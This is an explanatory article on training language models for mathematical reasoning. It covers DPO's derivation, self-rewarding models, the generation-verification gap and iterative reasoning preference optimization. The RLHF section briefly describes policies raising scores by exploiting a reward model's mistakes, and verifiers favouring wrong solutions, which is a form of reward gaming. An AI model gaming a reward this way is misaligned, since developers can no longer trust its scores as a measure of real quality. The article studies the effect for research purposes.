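# Self-generated rewards for language-model reasoning, and what they change in Direct Preference Optimization

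## How Direct Preference Optimization removes the separate reward model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. It writes by sampling from those probabilities one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but may not answer questions well, so developers train it further. Much of this further training uses comparisons in which a person or program marks the better of two answers to the same prompt.

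Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for training on such comparisons, as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. DPO drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

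Direct Preference Optimization still needs comparisons between answers. In the original method people supply them, at some expense, but the language model can also supply them, for example by grading its own answers or checking which result most of its attempts agree on. A self-reward is any score or ranking of a model's outputs that comes from the same model. Mathematics is convenient for testing self-rewards because researchers can check the final answers afterwards, whatever signal the training used.

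### Reasoning written out in steps

A chain of thought is the reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in its prompt showed only final answers. With worked solutions in the prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

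Training treats the chain of reasoning and the final answer as one output, but a score can be based on either part, and one can be right when the other is wrong. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which a Google model called LaMDA had reached the right answer, and found the reasoning sound in all but two, which had reached it by coincidence. Among 50 solutions with a wrong answer, 46% were correct apart from a minor slip such as a calculator error. A check on the final answer alone would have passed little bad reasoning in this sample, but it would have failed much reasoning that was nearly right. The sample is small, and the model is old and was solving simple problems.

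Three sets of problems come up again and again in experiments on mathematical reasoning:

- GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems (7,500 for training, 1,000 for testing) that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH has 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects, with difficulty levels from 1 to 5 and final answers that a program can mark by exact match, according to *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021); *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the split as 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing.
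- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a school competition from which MATH takes some of its problems, and *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) counts it as medium in difficulty on a range that runs from middle school to Olympiad.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF, an older method. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF in three stages to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

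The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to prompts (about 13,000 in this case), and training raises the probability that the model assigns to those answers.

The next step is to train the reward model. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to a prompt, and hired labellers rank them. Each ranking is split into preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and did this for about 33,000 prompts. They then trained the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, to give the chosen answer in each pair the higher number.

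In the last stage, the language model, usually called the policy during this training, writes answers and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model taken after supervised fine-tuning.

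The penalty matters because the reward model is only an estimate. Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that a reward model predicted the choices of labellers outside its training group about 70% of the time. A policy trained extensively to maximize such an estimate can raise its score by exploiting the estimate's mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar effect without further training the model that wrote the solutions. They trained a second network, a verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and returned the highest-scoring of many solutions. Results improved up to about 400 candidates and then got worse, apparently because a wider search found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

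RLHF also uses a lot of memory. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), PPO keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model, which estimates how much reward to expect while the policy is still writing an answer. DPO keeps only the policy and the reference model.

### From a reward to a policy and back

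Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a complete answer including its chain of thought, $r(x,y)$ for the reward, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model. The last stage of RLHF looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward, and the second is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the policy and reference model agree and grows as they differ more. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

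This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work. Put both terms under one average, divide by −beta, and the task becomes to minimise the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y) \;=\; \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

The denominator on the right looks like a probability distribution over answers except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, repairs that. What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between the policy and this repaired distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, and the policy has no influence on $Z(x)$. A KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore the repaired distribution itself:

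$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted towards high reward. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model gives them equally often. The best policy then gives the better answer 73% of the time when beta is 1, 88% of the time when beta is 0.5, and almost always when beta is 0.1.

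As a recipe for computing a policy the formula is close to useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues instead read it backwards. If a reward determines its best policy, then a policy also tells us which reward it is best for. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

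The awkward sum is still there, and it takes the comparisons to get rid of it. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two rewards into a probability that one answer beats the other. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one,

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_w)}{\exp r(x,y_w)+\exp r(x,y_l)} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

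where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. Reward models in RLHF already train on this formula. Only the difference between the two rewards enters it, and both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$. Subtract one from the other and the term disappears.

Nothing is left in the formula but probabilities that the policy and the reference model can compute. Training then adjusts the policy, now written $\pi_\theta$, so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

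$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The DPO loss is the loss for training a reward model, with the reward model's output replaced by beta times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability of the answer and the reference model's. This quantity, the implicit reward, is computed from the policy and the reference model it started from, so DPO needs no separate reward network.

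Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function is equivalent to one in this log-ratio form, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, in which case they produce the same Bradley–Terry probabilities and the same best policy. However, because each preference pair compares two answers to the same prompt, the data don't show whether an answer to one problem deserves more reward than an answer to another.

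The proof also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for some underlying reward. The loss can be computed even when this assumption fails, on pairs labelled by any person or program, and training on it moves the policy towards the reward that the labels imply. If the labels are systematically wrong, that reward is wrong too, and nothing in the algebra corrects it.

### What one update does

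Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which small changes to the parameters change the loss fastest. With $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A step against this gradient raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front, $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$, is a weight that scales the step. It equals one minus the probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the correct label. The weight is near 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected answer than for the chosen one, and near 0 when it is much lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could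 cause the language model to degenerate.

In the cafeteria problem, for example, the solution that ends in 9 is the chosen answer and the reply 27 is the rejected one. Beta is 0.1, the default value in the DPO paper. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same network, so both log-ratios are zero. Suppose that after some updates, the chosen answer is about 7.4 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and the rejected answer is about one twentieth as likely. The natural logarithms of those ratios are +2 and −3. The last column of the table swaps these two values, as if training had moved the policy in the wrong direction.

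| | Start of training | After some updates | Wrong way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, chosen answer | 0 | +2 | −3 |
| Log-ratio, rejected answer | 0 | −3 | +2 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Margin (chosen minus rejected) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Model's preference probability, σ(margin) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Loss, −log σ(margin) | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
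| Gradient weight | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

In the middle column, the policy has changed one probability sevenfold and the other twentyfold, but the preference probability has risen only from 0.50 to 0.62. This is because a small beta puts a low penalty on leaving the reference model, so the policy has to move far from it before the loss on the pair becomes small. With beta at 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same two log-ratios give a margin of 2.5, a preference probability of 0.92 and a loss of 0.08.

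The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −3, because both pairs differ by 5. But with −1 and −6, the chosen answer has become less likely than it was before training. The loss can therefore fall while the model becomes less likely to write the worked solution it was supposed to learn.

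The weighting has a drawback when labels are unreliable. Suppose 27 is wrongly labelled as the chosen answer over 9, and the policy's implicit reward correctly ranks 9 higher. The pair then gets a high weight because the implicit reward disagrees with the label. DPO cannot distinguish a mistake in the policy from a mistake in the label, so a method that generates its own labels has to keep label mistakes rare.

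### Three things that can stay fixed

The DPO paper's experiments were encouraging, but they didn't test mathematics or other multi-step reasoning. In summarizing Reddit posts, DPO beat human-written summaries in about 61% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while PPO beat them in 57% at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. The other tasks were single-turn dialogue and writing film reviews with a positive tone, and the largest models had 6 billion parameters.

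Papers that build on DPO often describe an older method's reward as "fixed" or "frozen" and their own as free of that limit. This description is ambiguous because at least three things can stay fixed while a policy trains: the parameters of a reward network, a set of labelled pairs collected before training, and the people, program or model that decides which of two answers is better.

DPO removes only the reward network and still needs preference judgments. In its basic form, people make these judgments before training starts, producing a fixed dataset of labelled pairs. Rafailov and colleagues implicitly show that the judgments can come from another source without changing the loss. Their film-review experiment needed a known standard of quality, so they used an existing sentiment classifier instead of people to label the data. They generated four continuations for each of 25,000 review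 openings and formed six preference pairs from each set of four.

The answers in a fixed dataset come from an earlier model, so they become less representative of the policy's typical answers and mistakes as the policy changes. Iterative DPO addresses this by collecting new data in rounds. Each round samples answers from the current model, labels them as pairs, and runs DPO to produce the model for the next round, which gives a series of models M1, M2, M3 and so on.

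Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, a paper mainly about a different loss function. They took a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through supervised fine-tuning and trained it with DPO on 10,000 human preference pairs. This model then wrote four answers to each of 20,000 new prompts. A reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public test bed for such methods, scored the answers, and the best and worst of each four became a new pair. Xu and colleagues then returned to the fine-tuned model and trained it on the old and new pairs together. The win rate against OpenAI's Davinci-003 rose from 50.2% after one round to 53.6% after two, with another language model judging the answers to 805 prompts.

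That gain is modest, and it does not isolate the effect of fresher answers, because the second round also had 20,000 more prompts than the first and used a reward model, which plain DPO does not. The pairs were new, but they were labelled by an outside network with frozen parameters, as in RLHF. Iterative DPO had therefore brought back the separate reward model that DPO was designed to remove, although it used that model only to label pairs and not during the training updates.

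| Method | Separate reward network | Labelled pairs | Source of the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes, frozen while the policy trains | Collected beforehand, to train the reward network | People, by way of the reward network |
| DPO in its basic form | None | Collected beforehand | Usually people |
| Iterative DPO in Xu and colleagues | Yes, frozen; it labels new pairs | Refreshed for the second round | People, then the reward network |
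| Iterative DPO with self-rewards | None | Refreshed every round | The model under training |

The reward model in RLHF need not stay frozen either. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can keep collecting comparisons on the current best policy and use them to train a new reward model, although most of their own comparisons came from the supervised models. The obstacle is that people must rank more answers for each update. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue that the size and quality of human preference data limit both RLHF and DPO. They instead have the model being trained score its own answers.

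Self-rewards change the source of the judgments, because the policy also acts as the judge. This judge is easy to consult and can label as many new answers as the policy can write. It may also get better at judging during training. But its errors are no longer independent of the policy's, so a policy that has learned to make a certain mistake may also have learned to score that mistake highly. An outside judge, such as the verifier used by Cobbe and colleagues, also makes errors, but they do not change every time the policy does.

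A trained reward model can score answers to any prompt, including prompts for which nobody has compared answers. RLHF can therefore train on unlabelled prompts. The last stage of InstructGPT used roughly 31,000 of them, and in the Reddit experiments PPO also used unlabelled posts that DPO did not. Basic DPO needs a labelled pair of answers for every prompt. But a policy trained with DPO can also score any answer, through its implicit reward, and a later method, DICE, uses this reward to label new data. Rafailov and colleagues had not tried this in 2023 but listed as a question for future work whether a DPO policy could learn usefully from labelling its own answers to unlabelled prompts.

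## Self-Rewarding Language Models: a model that scores its own answers

Yuan and colleagues had the model score its own answers. They gave it a question, one of its answers and a marking scheme, and it wrote a short justification followed by a score out of 5. The method worked well for general requests but helped very little with mathematics.

### Teaching one model to answer and to judge

The experiments began with Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta that had only been pretrained. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned it on two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote answers to prompts and ranked them. One set paired 3,200 prompts with top-ranked answers and taught the model to answer. The other contained 1,630 examples of judging answers.

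Open Assistant has human rankings of answers but no scores out of 5 or written justifications, so Yuan and colleagues used a model to generate the judging examples. They trained a copy of the model on the 3,200 answers alone and had it write evaluations. They kept only the evaluations whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. They also discarded some evaluations that gave a 4, because that score was so common. Fine-tuning on both the answers and the remaining evaluations produced M1.

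The marking scheme adds up points. An answer earns:

- one point for being relevant, even if it is incomplete
- a second for addressing a substantial part of the question
- a third for answering the basic elements of the question in a useful way
- a fourth for being direct, comprehensive, well organised and clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective
- a fifth for being tailored to the question, engaging and free of superfluous material, and for reflecting expert knowledge.

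The wording of the scheme strongly affects how often the model's scores agree with human rankings. Before the model had seen any judging examples, they agreed on 65.1% of pairs under this scheme and 26.6% under an older one, which asked the model to pick one of five described levels of quality.

### One round of training

Each round needs new prompts. To save time, Yuan and colleagues generated a pool of them in advance with Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose parameters stayed fixed, instead of with the model being trained. Llama 2-Chat was given eight examples at a time, six from the seed data and two written by a model. In a check on 30 cases, M1, M2 and M3 could all write new prompts too, although M2 and M3 tended to answer them as well.

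M1 then samples four answers to each prompt. It scores each answer three times and averages the scores, because they vary from one attempt to the next. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become the chosen and rejected answers of a pair. If all four averages are the same, the prompt yields no pair. The first round produced 3,964 pairs, and DPO on those pairs turned M1 into M2. M2 then generated and scored answers in the same way, producing 6,942 pairs, and DPO on those pairs turned M2 into M3.

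The model produced its own rewards, but the prompts came from elsewhere, and Yuan and colleagues used another outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to decide when to stop training. Every 200 training steps, they saved a copy of the model and had Claude 2 compare that copy's answers on 253 validation prompts with the previous copy's.

In an invented example, the prompt is "Pens come in packs of 12. How many packs does a teacher need to give 30 pupils two pens each?" The right answer is 5, because 30 × 2 = 60 and 60 ÷ 12 = 5.

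| Answer | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: "5." | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |
| B: "30 × 2 = 60 pens, and 60 ÷ 12 = 5 packs." | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 |
| C: A friendly explanation in numbered steps, with a tip about spare pens, which works out 60 ÷ 12 as 6 | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| D: "The teacher needs 60 pens," with no number of packs | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 |

C has the highest average and A the lowest, so C becomes the chosen answer and A the rejected one. DPO then makes C, which is polished but wrong, more likely relative to A, which is correct but shows no working. B, the only correct solution that shows its working, is left out of the pair. These scores are made up to show what the marking scheme permits. A careful judge might have caught the error in C, but the five criteria don't require checking for such errors.

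Two variations show that both the judging examples and the preference pairs matter. When Yuan and colleagues left out the judging examples, the model's scores mostly converged on 4, leaving only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The later models still improved, but by much less. In the other variation, they dropped the pairs and fine-tuned on 11,254 answers to which the model had given full marks. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%, so it did not improve. In this setting, the model needed the contrast between a better and a worse answer to learn from its own scores.

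### Higher win rates and longer answers

The table shows the three models' results. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 general prompts, and for each one GPT-4 chooses between the tested model's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's. MT-Bench consists of conversations in eight categories, and GPT-4 scores the tested model's answers out of 10. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions.

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
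|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings, by pair | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Mean answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench: humanities, extraction, STEM, roleplay, writing | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| MT-Bench: maths, coding, reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 57.51% | 54.51% | 53.13% |

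The win rate doubled in two rounds. M3 scored above Claude 2 (17.19%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%) on the same leaderboard. But its answers were also more than twice as long as M1's, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that an answer's length is known to correlate with its estimated quality. They did not separate the effect of length from that of better answers, so some unknown part of the gain may come from length alone. The marking scheme, which gives a point for being comprehensive, may have contributed to the extra length.

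Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, with three of them judging each pair without knowing which model had written which answer. Later models beat the baseline by wider margins, as they had when GPT-4 judged. This makes it less likely that the gains were an artifact of GPT-4's judging. However, 50 prompts is a small sample, the judges had developed the method, and people may prefer longer answers too.

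The agreement figures are the evidence for the paper's most ambitious claim, that the model becomes a better judge as it trains on its own judgments. Agreement rose by only 3 percentage points over two rounds, whereas the human-filtered judging examples had already raised it from 65.1% to 78.7% before the loop began. The test also used human answers from Open Assistant, but in the loop the model ranks its own answers. A model could get better at ranking human answers without getting better at ranking its own.

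### Why reasoning hardly gained

M3 solved about 34 fewer of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's public test set than M1, a drop small enough that chance could explain much of it. The fall on ARC-Challenge is larger but is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because the model writes no reasoning and the test takes the option it assigns the highest probability. On MT-Bench, the maths score rose from 3.05 to 3.50. The reasoning score rose from 4.35 to 4.80 but stayed below the 5.30 of the baseline model, which was trained only on the 3,200 answers. Overall, the loop left reasoning roughly where it was while general writing improved.

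Yuan and colleagues attribute the limited improvement in mathematics to the prompts. Open Assistant contains few reasoning tasks, and the new prompts are modeled on it, so few of the training pairs concerned mathematics. The researchers conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has.

The marking scheme is a second likely cause. Its five criteria cover relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. These qualities largely determine whether an answer to "suggest a birthday menu" is good, but a wrong solution to a maths problem can still do well on most of them.

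A better marking scheme would help only if the model could tell right solutions from wrong ones, and there was reason to doubt that it could. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again. The table shows the models' accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
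|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Every model was less accurate after correcting itself than before. Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found that those experiments used the known answer to stop the process once the model was right. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% and GPT-4's to 97.5%. Without it, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it did change, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. A debate in which several copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another reached 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a simple majority vote over the same number of responses, nine.

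Huang and colleagues conclude that the models cannot properly judge the correctness of their own reasoning. But their experiment also requires the model to write a better answer, and the instruction to report serious problems may push it to find some. When they instead told Llama 2-Chat to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy after one review was 58.0%, compared with 43.5% under the instruction to report problems. They also tested each model except GPT-3.5 on only 200 questions.

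Later evidence is slightly more favorable to self-correction. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment that planted errors in chains of thought and let the models continue. All the models sometimes noticed the errors and recovered, including those not advertised as able to do so. But excluding DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, success rates still fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points when the planted errors were in the model's own reasoning.

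### The generation-verification gap

A self-judge only has to pick better answers from the model's own samples than chance would. It can do this without being good at correcting answers, or even being right most of the time. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the generation-verification gap, which is the average quality of the answers after the judge has filtered or reweighted them, minus the average quality before. If the gap is zero or negative, training has nothing useful to pass on to the next model.

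The simplest case is a single problem and a judge that accepts or rejects each answer. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that are right, $a$ the probability that the judge accepts a right answer, and $b$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Among the accepted answers, the share that are right is $pa/(pa+(1-p)b)$. Subtracting $p$ gives

$$\text{gap} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(a-b)}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}$$

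The gap is positive whenever $a$ is larger than $b$ and the model gets the problem right sometimes but not always. A lenient judge can therefore be useful. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If half of the model's answers are right, 60% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 10 points. If only a tenth are right, the same judge raises the share to about 14%. The judge's errors matter more on hard problems because most of the answers it scores there are wrong.

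DPO uses pairs, so the condition is slightly different. When one answer is right and the other wrong, the judge must choose the right one more than half the time. If both answers are right or both are wrong, the model can only learn about other qualities from the pair, such as style.

Song and colleagues add that training must also transfer the quality of the filtered answers to the new model. They measured the gap for models that had only been pretrained, sampling 128 answers per problem. On GSM8K, models with half a billion parameters had gaps close to zero under most judging methods, while medium and large models nearly always had a positive gap if they reasoned before judging. Relative to the room left for improvement, the gap grew with the amount of pretraining computation.

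One of these models was Llama 2 70B, which Yuan and colleagues had used. It solved 48.4% of GSM8K problems. Filtering its answers by its own scores added 3.4 points, using yes-or-no verdicts added 4.0, and a knockout tournament between answers added 5.7. So the model could sometimes recognise its own correct solutions when asked about correctness. This makes it more likely that the marking scheme and the choice of prompts caused the flat maths results, rather than a complete inability to verify. The results also suggest that better prompts would have brought only a modest gain.

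When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of filtering and training on Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 models, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The models' answers also became less varied. The models were more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge fails to recognise rare correct answers, so the model converges on a common wrong one. The models did not lose variety when the researchers filtered with known answers instead.

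Some improvement in such experiments comes from formatting rather than judging. After the first round, two of the Qwen models scored higher than the filter could explain. Song and colleagues traced the excess to the trained models having learned to put their answers where the marking program looked for them. A higher benchmark score after self-training is therefore weak evidence that the self-reward was accurate.

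The gap also depends on the type of task. On questions of fact, every model's gap was below 1 point, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, which are easy to check in principle, most models had no gap, but Qwen-2 72B, which solved only 8.8% of them, gained 17 points by checking its own answers.

### How well recent models judge their own work

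Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that the gap doesn't simply keep growing as models improve, so we can't assume that today's self-judges are far more useful than those of 2024. They tested 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, including GSM8K and AIME. They measured the gap for a judge that accepts or rejects each answer, as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right.

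Models gained least from judging their own answers, somewhat more from judging those of another model in the same family, and most from judging those of an unrelated model. Older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 could still improve somewhat by judging their own answers, but the stronger reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1 family, gained almost nothing from it.

Lu and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true. The first is that reasoning models already check themselves while they solve a problem, so a second check has less left to find. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older families. The second is that a judge tends to accept wrong answers that resemble what it would have written. Across pairs of different models, the more alike their solutions were, the more wrong answers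 the judge accepted. Training for reasoning made the two Qwen families more accurate as solvers, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, count such correlated errors among the general risks of feedback that depends less on independent evidence.

Results differ for proofs, partly because there is more to check than a final number. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had former olympiad contestants and finalists mark more than 5,000 proofs by language models. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of a test sample, close to the 90.4% agreement between two human judges. But most models were less accurate when judging their own proofs. OpenAI's o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with at least 84.8% of those by each of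 three other models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini also did worst on their own work, and Alibaba's Qwen3 was the only exception.

Even so, self-judging helped in another study. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini, a reasoning model, write eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems and choose the best. A proof picked at random was correct 26% of the time. The chosen proof was correct 36% of the time when o4-mini marked each proof separately, and 47% when it compared proofs two at a time in a tournament. Lu and colleagues found negligible gains, but with different tasks and models, so the two results don't contradict each other. The advantage of comparing over scoring matters for DPO, which requires only a judgment of which of two answers is better, whereas Yuan and colleagues had their model score each answer alone.

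A judge can have high average accuracy and still be useless for selecting answers. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes using GPT-5 to mark 48 proofs of two very hard problems from the 2025 US olympiad, all of which had critical errors. GPT-5 rejected 41, so it was right 85% of the time, but the seven proofs it accepted were all wrong. Neither giving it a correct solution for comparison nor taking a majority vote over five verdicts solved the problem. Because every proof is wrong, $p$ in the formula above is zero, and no judge can create a gap by selecting among them. A training loop that turned these verdicts into pairs would still mark some of the proofs as chosen.

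Research mathematics raises the same difficulty in a milder form. In *LemmaBench* (2026), a test built from research-level lemmas, expert mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs that a language-model judge had accepted and confirmed 67–83% of them, depending on which model had written the proofs. A stricter version of the judge, which checked every step, tended instead to reject proofs over imprecisions that a human would think insignificant.

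*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) also reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so. Models trained only to produce solutions improved little at judging them, and some got worse. Self-Rewarding Language Models mostly resemble this second group, because every new training pair after M1 consists of answers, not judgments. Later methods add training for the judge, or have it compare one reasoning step at a time.

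## Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization: preferences between chains of thought when the answers are known

Self-Rewarding Language Models barely improved performance in mathematics, and either the labels or DPO itself could have been at fault. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, ran a similar loop with better labels. The model still wrote both solutions in every pair, but the researchers picked the winner using a known answer, meaning a correct final answer supplied with the training problem. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 81.6%, so preference training on a model's own chains of thought can improve its mathematics when the labels are good. About two thirds of the first round's gain depended on a change to the loss, which later work found can do harm.

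### Thirty solutions and ten pairs per problem

Pang and colleagues started from Llama 2-Chat 70B and used only GSM8K's training problems. One round has four steps:

1. The current model writes 30 solutions to each problem, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
2. A program puts the solutions whose final answer matches the known answer in one group and the rest in another.
3. The program pairs correct solutions with wrong ones until the problem has ten pairs, reusing solutions if one group runs out.
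4. Training on the pairs produces the next model. The model that wrote the solutions is both the starting point and the reference model.

Each round used 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. A problem that the model always gets right yields no pairs, because there is no wrong solution to reject. A problem that it always gets wrong would also yield none, so the researchers included GSM8K's human-written solution in the correct group, which added a little human reasoning to the training. In the third and fourth rounds they made the sampling more random, hoping to still get enough wrong solutions from a model that now made fewer mistakes.

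With $|y_w|$ for the number of tokens in the chosen solution, the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x, y_w, y_l) \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The second part is a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which falls as the chosen solution becomes more probable, regardless of the rejected one's probability. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same quantity, so the method does DPO and fine-tuning on the chosen solutions at the same time. After trying several values, Pang and colleagues set alpha, the weight of the NLL term, to 1 and beta to 0.1.

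### What the known answers taught

The table shows accuracy on three test sets, with one answer per problem. All the rows start from the same model. Pang and colleagues ran the fourth round only on GSM8K.

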